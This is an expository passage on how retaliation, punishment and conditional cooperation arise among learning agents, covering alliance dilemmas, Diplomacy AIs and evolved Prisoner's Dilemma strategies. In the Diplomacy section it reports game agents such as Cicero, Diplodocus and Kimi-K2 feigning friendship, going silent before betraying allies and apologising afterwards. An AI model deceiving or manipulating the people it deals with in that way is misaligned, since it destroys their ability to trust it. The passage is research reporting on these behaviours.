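In the cooking task used by Strouse and colleagues, every soup delivery rewarded both cooks equally, so neither could gain at the other's expense. The results therefore can't show whether an agent would punish or forgive a cheat. With untrained partners, whose networks still had random weights, the full method, fictitious co-play, averaged 8.6 deliveries per episode. A version that had trained only with fully trained partners averaged 1.0, probably because it had never learned what to do when the other cook contributes nothing, rather than because it was refusing to work with a useless partner. Strouse and colleagues also paired their agents with 114 people, who preferred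 the fictitious co-play agent to the alternatives, which is good evidence that it coordinates well.

### Three players and the alliance dilemma

The minimax argument no longer holds when a third player joins a zero-sum game. Two players can then both gain at the third's expense, so each has something to lose if their alliance ends, and a threat to end it can work. Hughes and colleagues point out that the minimax theorem has no general counterpart for more than two players.

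One of their examples is close to matching pennies. Three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choose the same side, each gets 1/3 of a point. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. The total is always 1, which for strategic purposes is the same as zero-sum. Suppose the third player stubbornly shows heads. The other two then face this game, own payoff first:

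| | Ally shows tails | Ally shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Show tails | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Show heads | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The other two players do best together if both show tails, which leaves the stubborn player with nothing. But a player who shows tails alone gets nothing, and showing heads never gives a lower payoff than showing tails. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, meaning that once the third player's policy is fixed, the remaining two face a social dilemma, a game in the same family as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their simulations, two agents that learned by making small improvements to their own payoffs both ended up showing heads and got 1/3 each, unless they started at the ideal solution.

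To estimate how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player and tried 11 fixed policies for the stubborn player. In 54% of the games, at least one of those policies created an alliance dilemma. This suggests that the problem isn't rare, although the games are very small and the figure depends on how the researchers drew the payoffs.

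They then trained neural networks on a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and, on its turn, must give one to another player or discard it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share 1 point. Two players who swap chips would tie for first and get 1/2 each. But whoever gives first risks getting nothing back, and no player gains by giving a chip to a rival who won't give one back. Three independent learners soon discarded all their chips and tied, getting 1/3 each.

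The researchers then replaced one learner with a scripted player that, much like Tit for Tat, gave when another learner gave and withheld when that learner withheld. That learner began to give, and the pair got 1/2 each. Conditional cooperation had become profitable in a game whose payoffs always add up to the same total, though the learners hadn't invented it. The third player, shut out of the alliance, could no longer affect its own reward, and its choices began to fluctuate at random, as one would expect.

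Hughes and colleagues also let the agents sign contracts to exchange chips. In one version, a signatory that didn't keep its promise within six time steps lost 1 point. Agents at first learned never to sign, because early in training they broke most contracts by accident and were penalized. The researchers had to force some signatures during training before the agents learned that keeping contracts was worthwhile and formed two-player alliances. But the program imposed the penalty, and the other signatory lost nothing when it did, so the experiment shows that punishment can sustain an alliance, not that agents learn to punish.

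### Agents that punish broken agreements in Diplomacy

In the full game of Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. A unit usually needs support from another unit to push back a defender, and that support can come from another player. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that negotiations are private and non-binding, so long-term trust can be critical even though the game is zero-sum.

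Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested the effects of punishment in this setting. They froze the networks of agents that had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, and added a procedure for agreeing on contracts about the next turn. One protocol let two players agree not to attack each other, and the other let them agree on exactly what every one of their units would do. Agents that could make binding contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate.

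The researchers then made the contracts breakable and compared several kinds of agent:

| Agent | Keeps its own contracts? | After another player breaks a contract with it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always | Carries on as before |
| Conditional Deviator | Only when keeping them looks best for the next turn | Carries on as before |
| Binary Negotiator | Always | Makes no more agreements with that player |
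| Sanctioning Agent | Always | Tries to lower that player's chance of winning |
| Learned Deviator | Until breaking one looks profitable and safe | Carries on as before |

Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. Binary Negotiators cut that advantage sharply and reversed it in some combinations of agents. Sanctioning Agents were more effective still, and when they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. These results come from 10,000 games for each combination.

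A Sanctioning Agent normally picks the action that gives it the best estimated chance of winning, V_i. After player j breaks a contract, it instead maximises:

V_i − αV_j

The researchers set α to 1, so the agent weighted lowering the offender's chances as heavily as raising its own. With only two players, V_j is 1 − V_i, and the formula becomes (1 + α)V_i − α. This ranks actions in the same order as V_i, so a sanctioner would play just as it did before the offence. With seven players, an action can lower the offender's chances without raising the sanctioner's by the same amount. Suppose a sanction takes 6 percentage points off the offender's chance of winning and the other six players share them equally. The sanctioner gains 1 point and the five bystanders gain the other 5. If carrying out the attack lowers the sanctioner's own chance by more than 1 point, the sanctioner takes a net loss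 to provide a deterrent that protects everybody.

Both kinds of defensive agent punish an offender until the game ends, even if it goes back to keeping its word. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, call the Sanctioning Agent "an opponent with a grudge". We therefore can't tell from comparing the two designs whether a shorter punishment would have deterred deviators equally well.

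The researchers tuned the Learned Deviator to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. They adjusted two thresholds, one for how much it stood to gain by breaking a contract and one for how strongly the others could still retaliate. The best version kept 99.8% of its non-aggression contracts, or 99.7% under the more detailed protocol. In games where it did break one, it waited until turn 82 of 101 on average, when the others had little power left to retaliate. It won only 1.7% more games than a Sanctioning Agent, or 1.0% more under the more detailed protocol.

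The agent that faced retaliation therefore learned to be honest. This doesn't show that training produces retaliators, because the researchers wrote the sanctioning rule themselves. Their analysis suggests that sanctioning might not last. It badly hurts a Sanctioning Agent's own results when many players break agreements, and the agent can gain a little by stopping or by breaking contracts itself. The researchers describe a population of such agents as only close to an equilibrium, and suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might be needed to sustain cooperation.

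### What self-play learned in the full game

DORA is a better test of what training produces by itself, because Bakhtin and colleagues also trained it from scratch on the seven-player game, without messages. Equal players would each score about 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Even DORAs from two separate training runs did badly against each other. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the numbers were reversed.

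When a group of Diplomacy agents crushes every outsider, Bakhtin and colleagues attribute it to shared habits, a simpler explanation than punishment of strangers. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so players need the same habits, and each training run develops its own. One run of seven-player self-play could therefore settle on habits that include retaliation while another settles on habits that don't, and the rules of the game don't determine which.

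Later developers dealt with the mismatch by keeping their agents close to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) introduced Diplodocus, which plays without messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which follows the same approach but negotiates in ordinary language. Cicero's self-play training penalised moves that differed too much from what humans do. Over 40 online games, it averaged 25.8% of the points, against 12.4% for its human opponents.

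People take revenge in Diplomacy, so an agent held close to human play could have picked up the habit. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion and co-author of the paper, said that human players "start getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that", as quoted in Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*. This is the impression of one expert involved in the project, but it fits the design. Cicero predicts what each player will do this turn and chooses a strong reply. It doesn't plan how its messages will affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so it can't work out that punishing a player now would earn it respect later.

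In one published example, Cicero is playing France, is at war with England, and proposes a truce. If England accepts, Cicero expects it to withdraw and pulls its own fleet back as agreed. If England replies that it can't trust France after fighting all game, Cicero sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh. It attacks because it now puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, so the move is a response to a forecast, though it could easily pass for retaliation. A more reassuring reply would have changed that forecast.

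The agents also betrayed players when they had an opportunity. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, recalls playing Austria while Diplodocus repeatedly supported his units to signal friendship. When he began to cooperate and left an opening, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. Cicero, whose messages had to match its plans, often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray. If it still needed that player afterwards, it might apologise for not having seen a message in time. Human players would stop trusting Cicero if it tried this on them twice, but Zijlstra says it worked well the first time.

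Language models that weren't trained in a Diplomacy league also behave opportunistically. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a game in which Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that a weaker model playing Italy withdraw its armies. Kimi-K2 invaded two game years later, although Italy had kept every agreement. In another game, Kimi-K2 gave in to similar demands from OpenAI's o3, which then eliminated it.

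## When retaliation pays in a mixed-motive population

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a retaliator can threaten to take away the gains from cooperation. Retaliation earns reward only if the threatened loss outweighs what the other player could gain by defecting, and if retaliators meet each other often enough to make up for what defectors take from them.

### How long a match must last

Let δ be the probability that the match continues after each round. Against Grim, a player who always cooperates expects a total of:

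3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives:

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At this threshold, a match lasts two rounds on average. Permanent defection is the harshest threat available in this game, so no threat can sustain full cooperation if the average match is shorter than that.

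Tit for Tat needs somewhat longer matches than Grim to deter defection. A player can defect against it once, accept one round of retaliation and then go back to cooperating. Over those two rounds the player gets 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3δ, so Tit for Tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3, which means matches of at least three rounds on average. When δ is between 0.5 and 2/3, Grim deters this defection, but Tit for Tat does not. Above 2/3 both do, so at the discount factor of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used, Grim's extra severity would deter nothing more.

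### The folk theorem

Cooperation backed by threats is only one of many stable outcomes. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes the folk theorem for repeated games. If δ is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least the mutual-defection payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium.

Some of these equilibria are quite unfair. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round, while Bob cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If either departs from this pattern, both defect for the rest of the match. Ann averages 1.5 points a round and Bob averages 4. With δ = 0.9, Ann still does best to comply. Defecting in the first round would give her an expected total of 14 points, against 15.8 for complying, and she would lose more by defecting in an even round. Retaliation sustains this arrangement just as well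 as it sustains equal cooperation.

The theorem identifies outcomes that can last once players reach them, but it doesn't determine which one a training run will reach. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every value of δ, so we also need to know how retaliators do while they are still rare.

### How many retaliators it takes

With δ = 0.9 (ten rounds on average), the expected totals for the row player are:

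| | Against a retaliator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 30 | 9 |
| Defector | 14 | 10 |

Two retaliators cooperate throughout and each get 3 points a round. When a retaliator meets a defector, the retaliator gets 0 and the defector gets 5 in the first round, then both get 1 in each of the other nine.

Let r be the share of retaliators in the population. They do better than defectors if:

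30r + 9(1 − r) > 14r + 10(1 − r)

This simplifies to r > 1/17, or about 6%. A small minority of retaliators is enough because a retaliator scores only 1 point less than a defector would against a defector, but 16 points more against a retaliator. For a match of n rounds on average, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is 20% for four rounds and about 0.5% for a hundred.

Below the threshold, retaliators can spread only by chance. In very long matches the loss in the first round hardly matters, and even one retaliator can be more likely to take over than a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with 100 players, in which a single Tit for Tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer.

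The calculation applies to both Grim and Tit for Tat, because an unconditional defector never cooperates and so never gives either strategy an opportunity to forgive. Selection against such defectors can therefore favour retaliation without favouring or disfavouring grudges.

The same arithmetic is useful for a single learner. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, note that one agent's reinforcement learning is equivalent to evolution among the strategies it can use, with a particular form of mutation. Suppose a learner has to choose between retaliating and always defecting, and draws its opponents from a pool with shares r of retaliators, c of always-cooperators and d of defectors. Retaliating earns more if:

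16r > 20c + d

The always-cooperators make the biggest difference, because a defector gets 50 points from each of them and a retaliator only 30. If the pool is full of them, this learner therefore learns to exploit them. But a neural network isn't limited to these two strategies, and could learn to test its partners and treat them differently.

### How successful retaliation wears away

Once retaliators have taken over, nobody defects, so an always-cooperator gets the same 30 points per match as a retaliator. Selection then favours neither strategy, and the share of always-cooperators drifts at random. If players sometimes defect by mistake, always-cooperators even have an advantage, because after one mistake two Tit for Tat players can keep retaliating against each other for many rounds.

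The drift eventually lets defectors back in. A rare defector gets 14 points from each retaliator and 50 from each always-cooperator, while everyone else averages 30, so it outscores them once always-cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population. Under the replicator equation, a few defectors that arrive when always-cooperators are half the population stay rare and then die out, because they lower the scores of always-cooperators most and retaliators become more common again. If always-cooperators are nine-tenths of the population when the defectors arrive, too few retaliators remain by the time the always-cooperators have gone, and the defectors take over.

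Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations with random mutations cycled from always-defect to Tit for Tat, then to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. Even so, the population could spend nearly all its time at Tit for Tat. Their model had only these three strategies, two of which cooperate. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show that including so few strategies somewhat inflates cooperation. When they included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, average cooperation fell, although reciprocity still evolved.

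García and van Veelen removed the limit on strategies. In one of their simulations, 512 players started as unconditional defectors, and mutations could turn their strategies into programs of any length. Average payoffs kept rising and falling as the population moved between high cooperation and widespread defection. The population could escape defection with the help of a strategy that defects first and then copies its partner. This strategy does as well as the defectors around it, so it can spread by chance. A new strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying can then establish cooperation with it.

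García and van Veelen argue that more sophisticated strategies would not end these cycles, and that the way new strategies arise has more influence on the level of cooperation. Population training adds a store of old opponents, which their model lacks. If 5% of a learner's matches are against frozen defectors from early in training, retaliating earns it an average of 0.45 points more per match than always cooperating (9 points instead of 0 in each match against a defector). This small but steady advantage could keep retaliation from being lost to drift.

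### Extortion and generosity

Conditional cooperation can also serve to extract an unequal share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a memory-one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. An extortioner chooses this relation:

own score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

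An extortioner's average score exceeds 1, the payoff from mutual defection, by χ times as much as its opponent's does, where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. One such strategy, with χ = 3, cooperates with probabilities (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) after CC, CD, DC and DD. The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. It then averages 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner averages 3.73.

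Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that changed its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its own score. Against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5, the opponent ended up cooperating fully in every run and averaged 1.59 points, while the extortioner averaged 3.94. The extortioner never changed its strategy, and its advantage came entirely from the opponent's learning.

Extortion does less well when it has to spread through a population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) point out in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that two extortioners hold each other down to the mutual-defection payoff, so extortion becomes less profitable as it becomes more common. In their simulations, extortioners could drift into a population of defectors and end defection's dominance, but Win-Stay Lose-Shift usually then replaced them. With their settings, extortion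 lasted only in populations of up to about ten players, where outscoring one's few rivals can matter more than scoring well.

The result was different when the two players came from separate populations that evolved at different speeds. The slower population learned to extort and the faster one gave in, leaving the slower side with more than 90% of the gains on average. A frozen policy facing a learner is an extreme case. If a frozen extortioner is in the pool, training will tend to teach the learner to accept its terms, although the result won't update the extortioner's weights.

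In large populations, Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection favours strategies that do the reverse of extortion. They used a donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. A generous strategy enforces:

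2 − opponent's score = χ × (2 − own score), with χ between 0 and 1

If cooperation breaks down, the generous player therefore loses more than its opponent. In a population of N players under weak selection, no newcomer has an advantage over a strategy of this kind if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1). For 100 players, this threshold is about 0.51, so a generous player can lose up to about twice as much as the opponent it punishes without giving newcomers an advantage.

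One strategy with χ = 0.6 has the vector (1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2). It cooperates 30% of the time after its partner exploits it and 20% of the time after mutual defection. Against an unconditional defector, it averages −0.22 points a round, while the defector averages 0.67. The defector finishes well ahead, but it could have earned 2 points a round by cooperating, so the retaliation still deters defection.

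Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that began with extortionate strategies, and on average the populations evolved towards generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance, except when the population was very small. The robust generous strategies all sometimes cooperate after mutual defection, which Grim never does. This is fairly strong theoretical evidence against grudges in large populations of memory-one players, but it is less clear how far it applies to neural networks that remember whole episodes.

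Hilbe and colleagues found that strategies like Win-Stay Lose-Shift dominate larger populations, whereas Stewart and Plotkin constructed a strategy that can replace it. In both cases, the successful strategies retaliate and can also restore cooperation. More recently, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) reported that learning agents found a reciprocal strategy with a memory of two rounds, which also did well in evolving populations.

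Experiments with people support Press and Dyson's view that how well extortion does depends on how the opponent adapts. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had people play against extortionate or generous strategies. People refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, even though this lowered their earnings, and extortion earned less than generosity. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long and people knew that they were playing a computer. A plausible explanation is that people saw little point in refusing to cooperate with a program that would not change its strategy.

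### Who pays for punishment

Withholding cooperation from a defector immediately earns 1 point instead of 0. Punishment that lowers the punisher's own score is harder to explain, especially in groups, where one member takes the loss and everybody benefits if the offender behaves better.

Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe a free-rider problem with punishment. Players who cooperate but leave the punishing to others get the benefits without the losses, so they can do better than the punishers. Henrich and Boyd also note that even when punishers personally gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment can spread only to a modest share of the population.

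One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. But *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that this can stabilise almost any behaviour, even one that benefits no one. Suppose the members of a group must perform a useless ritual that costs 1 point, and the others take 3 points from anyone who skips it or fails to punish someone who did. As long as punishing costs less than 3 points, each member does best to perform the ritual and punish those who don't.

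In computer models, the results also depend on who may punish whom. García and Traulsen compare versions of a game in which players can contribute to a shared pot, take part without contributing, or stay out for a fixed payoff. If only contributors can punish, and they can punish only players who take part without contributing, punishment spreads and supports high levels of cooperation. If everyone can punish everyone, cooperation collapses. It recovers if players who stay out can neither punish nor be punished. An experimenter who lets agents punish only cheats therefore partly determines the result in advance.

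Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, showed the free-rider problem in reinforcement learning. In their simplest game, ten agents choose once per episode whether to contribute, defect, stay out, or contribute and punish defectors. Punishing costs 0.35 points for each defector. The learning rule compares the expected reward from punishing with that from contributing alone, and the difference is:

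−0.35 × (expected number of defectors among the other agents)

Punishing earns a lower payoff than merely contributing whenever anyone might defect, so training moves agents from punishing to merely contributing. Defectors then face less punishment and cooperation breaks down, whatever the starting point. When punishers also punished contributors who didn't punish, some starting points led to stable cooperation. Dong and colleagues got a similar effect by encouraging agents that behaved alike to punish in similar ways.

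Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes another solution, a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters collectively. Ordinary independent learners would have to discover how to coordinate this punishment on their own.

### Which benefits training credits

Dong and colleagues' formula has no term for what defectors learn from punishment. A punished defector may behave better after its next weight update, but the punisher's own update doesn't take this into account. Whether training reinforces retaliation depends on how the retaliation helps:

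| What retaliation does | When the benefit arrives | Does ordinary reinforcement learning credit it? | Can it work on a frozen opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops losses to a defector | At once | Yes | Yes |
| Changes a reactive opponent's behaviour | Later in the episode | Yes, if the agent tries it and doesn't discount the future too heavily | Yes |
| Changes what a learning opponent becomes | In later episodes | No | No |

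Over ten rounds against an unconditional defector, an always-cooperator scores 0 points and a retaliator scores 9. The learner's reward rises in the same round that it stops cooperating, so this is the easiest benefit of retaliation to learn. It doesn't depend on deterrence, since the defector never changes its behavior.

An agent can earn more against an opponent that reacts. Suppose a frozen bully defects until its partner first defects, and then cooperates for as long as the partner does. If the partner defects again, the bully defects for the rest of the match. In matches that last ten rounds on average, an always-cooperator gets nothing from this bully. A learner that cooperates in the first round, defects once and then returns to cooperation gets about 25 points. Grim gets about 12, because it is still defecting when the bully starts to cooperate, so the bully goes back to defecting.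 Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover retaliation that stops against such opponents because the whole benefit arrives within the episode, but the agent has to try the right sequence often enough to learn that it earns more.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not teach an agent to retaliate in order to change its opponent's future policy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course on cooperation between AI systems, distinguishes learning a best response to an opponent's policy from learning a best response to its learning algorithm, which it calls opponent shaping. Ordinary reinforcement learning does only the first. It adds up rewards within an episode and treats the opponent as part of the environment. If retaliation in one episode makes the opponent more cooperative after its next update, the agent will receive higher rewards in later episodes, but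 nothing connects those rewards to the retaliation.

Much of what people mean by deterrence works this way. If a partner cooperates from the first round because it has learned that agents like the retaliator retaliate, it must have learned this in earlier episodes. The retaliator then benefits from a reputation that its own training never rewarded it for building.

This benefit cannot arise against frozen opponents, such as the partners in fictitious co-play or the past players in a league. A league's current opponents are still learning, so retaliation could change how they later play, but the retaliator's weight updates would not account for this effect.

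Copying whole agents could in principle supply the missing credit. If an agent's retaliation teaches its opponents to cooperate and so raises its own score, the program may copy its weights over a rival's. But those opponents also become better partners for everyone else, including agents that never took a loss to punish anyone. Copying would favour the retaliator only if its opponents could recognise it and cooperated with it more than with others.

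## How harshly evolved Prisoner's Dilemma strategies retaliate

Selection against unconditional defectors favours retaliation, but not grudges in particular. Learning how severe the favoured retaliation is requires opponents that respond to it in many different ways. The Axelrod library contains well over a hundred strategies, and two studies used it to evolve new ones. Harper and colleagues trained strategies to score as many points as possible, which produced quick retaliators that never defected first. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) trained strategies to take over a population, which more often produced permanent grudges or strategies that cooperate almost only with copies of themselves.

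### Training for points

Harper and colleagues trained candidates that included lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines, which switch between a limited number of internal states in response to the opponent's moves. Each candidate played the library's existing strategies rather than the other candidates, so the pool of opponents stayed the same throughout training. The researchers then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with matches of 200 rounds. Players didn't know how long a match would last and couldn't identify their opponents.

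Strategies trained on total payoff took the top 11 places. The winner was a lookup table that used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. It averaged 2.955 points a round, close to the 3 points that unbroken cooperation earns. The leading strategies never defected first, cooperated with each other and retaliated quickly against defectors.

The evolved strategies seldom outscored their opponents. A player finishes a match ahead only if it defects against a cooperating opponent more often than the opponent does the same to it. The lookup table that won the tournament finished ahead of 48 of its 175 opponents on average. Always-defect finished ahead of about 162, but its total score was too low for the top 15.

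Fool Me Once, a hand-written strategy that ignores one defection and defects permanently after a second, came 14th with 2.844 points a round. It scored only about 4% less than the winner, so permanent retaliation after a second defection lowers a strategy's score little when nobody makes mistakes. Grudger, which defects permanently after the first defection, finished outside the top 15.

### What errors do to a grudge

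Harper and colleagues also ran the tournament with 5% noise, meaning that each move had a 5% chance of flipping to its opposite. Scores fell for everyone, and the order changed (a dash means outside the top 15):

| Strategy | No noise: place, points a round | 5% noise: place, points a round |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, trained without noise | 1st, 2.955 | – |
| 16-state machine, trained without noise | 3rd, 2.952 | 10th, 2.375 |
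| 16-state machine, trained with noise | 5th, 2.919 | 3rd, 2.515 |
| Neural network, trained without noise | 7th, 2.912 | 4th, 2.410 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | 11th, 2.864 | 2nd, 2.534 |
| DBS (hand-written, designed for noise) | 12th, 2.857 | 1st, 2.573 |
| Fool Me Once | 14th, 2.844 | – |
| Spiteful Tit for Tat | – | 9th, 2.383 |
| Grudger | – | – |

Spiteful Tit for Tat plays Tit for Tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, and then defects for the rest of the match. It may have done better than Grudger with noise because accidents trigger its grudge less often. If a partner intends to cooperate in every round, its first accidental defection comes after 20 rounds on average, so Grudger typically spends most of a 200-round match punishing an accident. Two accidental defections in a row take 420 rounds on average, so Spiteful Tit for Tat will often finish the match without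 starting a grudge. Real partners may retaliate, which makes two defections in a row more likely, but Grudger still starts its grudge much sooner on average.

The two neural networks give the clearest evidence that noise in training makes strategies milder. They had the same form and differed mainly in whether errors occurred during training. In the noisy tournament, the network trained without noise beat 138 opponents on average, while the one trained with noise beat only 75 but scored more points. The network trained without noise defected more often without being punished, but it lost more cooperation as a result. The two state machines showed the same pattern less strongly, with 103 wins for the one trained without noise and 89 for the other. Grudger beat about 156 opponents, more than either network, and still missed the top 15 on points.

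### Why harsh opponents produce polite strategies

The trained strategies didn't defect early to find out which opponents would tolerate it. Both teams suggest this was because the training pool contained strategies that retaliate harshly, such as Grudger and Fool Me Once.

Suppose a player tests its opponent by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2. If the opponent doesn't retaliate in round 2, the player defects from then on. If the opponent does retaliate, the player cooperates once more to see whether it forgives. Over 200 rounds, the test changes the player's total as follows:

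| Opponent | Total without the test | Total with the test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 600 | 998 | +398 |
| Tit for Tat | 600 | 599 | −1 |
| Grudger | 600 | 202 | −398 |

One Grudger in the pool cancels what a player gains from one always-cooperator by defecting to test its opponents. Tit for Tat barely discourages this testing, because it forgives as soon as the player cooperates again. In this example, only permanent grudges lower the player's score enough to select against testing.

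A harsh pool therefore selects for caution rather than harshness in the learner. The strategies trained for points learned to avoid triggering Grudger's retaliation, and most did not need to hold grudges themselves. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither team repeated the training without the harsh strategies.

At least one strategy trained for points, a smaller lookup table that used the opponent's first move and each player's last move, always defected against an opponent that had defected in the first round. In that pool, an opening defection may have been a good sign that the opponent would keep defecting. Harper and colleagues found more generally that lookup tables with access to the opening rounds did better than those without.

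### Training to take over a population

Knight and colleagues used a Moran process, a model of birth and death in a population of fixed size:

1. Every member plays every other member and adds up its points.
2. The program picks one member to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its total.
3. The copy replaces a member chosen at random.
4. The process repeats until only one strategy remains.

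This resembles the copying step in population-based training, although a weak member can still reproduce by luck. The researchers tested all pairs of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14. A strategy started with one member, half the members or all but one. The journal version, *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), reports 200 rounds per match and 1,000 runs from each starting mix.

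They also evolved three finite state machines, called TF1, TF2 and TF3, for this process. They scored each candidate by its average chance of taking over the population from a starting share of one half, against 150 opponents from the library.

TF1 and TF2 each evolved an opening signal, or handshake, that the researchers hadn't programmed. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. If the opponent has made the same three moves, TF1 cooperates from then on, though it still retaliates if the opponent later defects. If the opponent's opening differs, TF1 defects. Only one other strategy in the study managed to establish cooperation with TF1, and that took about 20 rounds. TF2 opens with one cooperation and two defections when it plays a copy of itself, and it cooperates with only a few other strategies.

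To see why evolution favoured a signal, consider TF1 and Grudger in a population of 12, the size in which TF1 evolved. Two TF1s lose only 2 points each to the signal and total 598. Two Grudgers total 600. When TF1 meets Grudger, its defection in round 3 ends cooperation, and TF1 gets 208 points to Grudger's 203. Each member's total against the other 11 is then:

| Number of TF1s | Each TF1's total | Each Grudger's total |
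|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,288 | 6,203 |
| 6 | 4,238 | 4,218 |
| 11 | 6,188 | 2,233 |

A lone TF1 does terribly because it has no copies to cooperate with. When it makes up half the population, it has a small advantage, which grows as it spreads. Training always started with the strategy at half the population, so it rewarded the signal. It might not have done so if it had started from a single copy. By letting copies recognise one another, such a signal also allows copying to favour a strategy whose benefits would otherwise go to everyone.

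TF1's treatment of outsiders isn't retaliation, because TF1 defects against Grudger before Grudger has defected. Ending cooperation lowers TF1's own score in the match by almost 400 points, which fits the definition of spite used here if we count only points. But TF1 was trained for takeover, and defecting serves that objective by lowering Grudger's score too.

TF3 evolved with 1% noise and has no signal. It cooperates with any strategy that cooperates, but after a few defections it defects for the rest of the match. Grim does the same after a single defection. Knight and colleagues expected noise to make signals less reliable, which might explain why TF3 lacks one. But TF3 also had fewer internal states and evolved in a smaller population, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of noise.

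### How population size changes the ranking

With two players, a strategy's chance of taking over depends on outscoring its only rival, so lowering the rival's score helps as much as raising its own. In larger populations, strategies also earn points from playing copies of themselves, and those that can't cooperate with their copies fall behind. The table ranks each of the 164 strategies first as a single invader and then as a resident population facing one invader, which are the same test when there are only two players.

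| Strategy | 2 players | 3 players | 7 players | 14 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 2 | 43 / 29 | 87 / 97 | 101 / 102 |
| Aggravater (defects three times, then plays Grudger) | 3 | 50 / 42 | 103 / 106 | 117 / 115 |
| Extortioner (ZD-Extort-4) | 16 | 81 / 68 | 136 / 114 | 145 / 117 |
| Grudger | 10 | 2 / 7 | 7 / 10 | below 16 / 12 |
| Fool Me Once | 15 | 6 / 13 | 3 / below 16 | 8 / below 16 |
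| TF3 | 14 | 4 / 9 | 9 / 11 | 16 / 13 |
| TF1 | 7 | 13 / 3 | 39 / 2 | 46 / 2 |
| 16-state machine trained for points | 31 | 11 / below 16 | 1 / below 16 | 1 / below 16 |

Always-defect, Aggravater and the extortioner did much worse once there were more than two players. Grudger did not, because it cooperates fully with copies of itself. It was one of the best invaders in groups of three and remained a good resident in groups of 14. Aggravater retaliates in the same way but opens with three defections, so its poor results show that the unprovoked defections were its main handicap.

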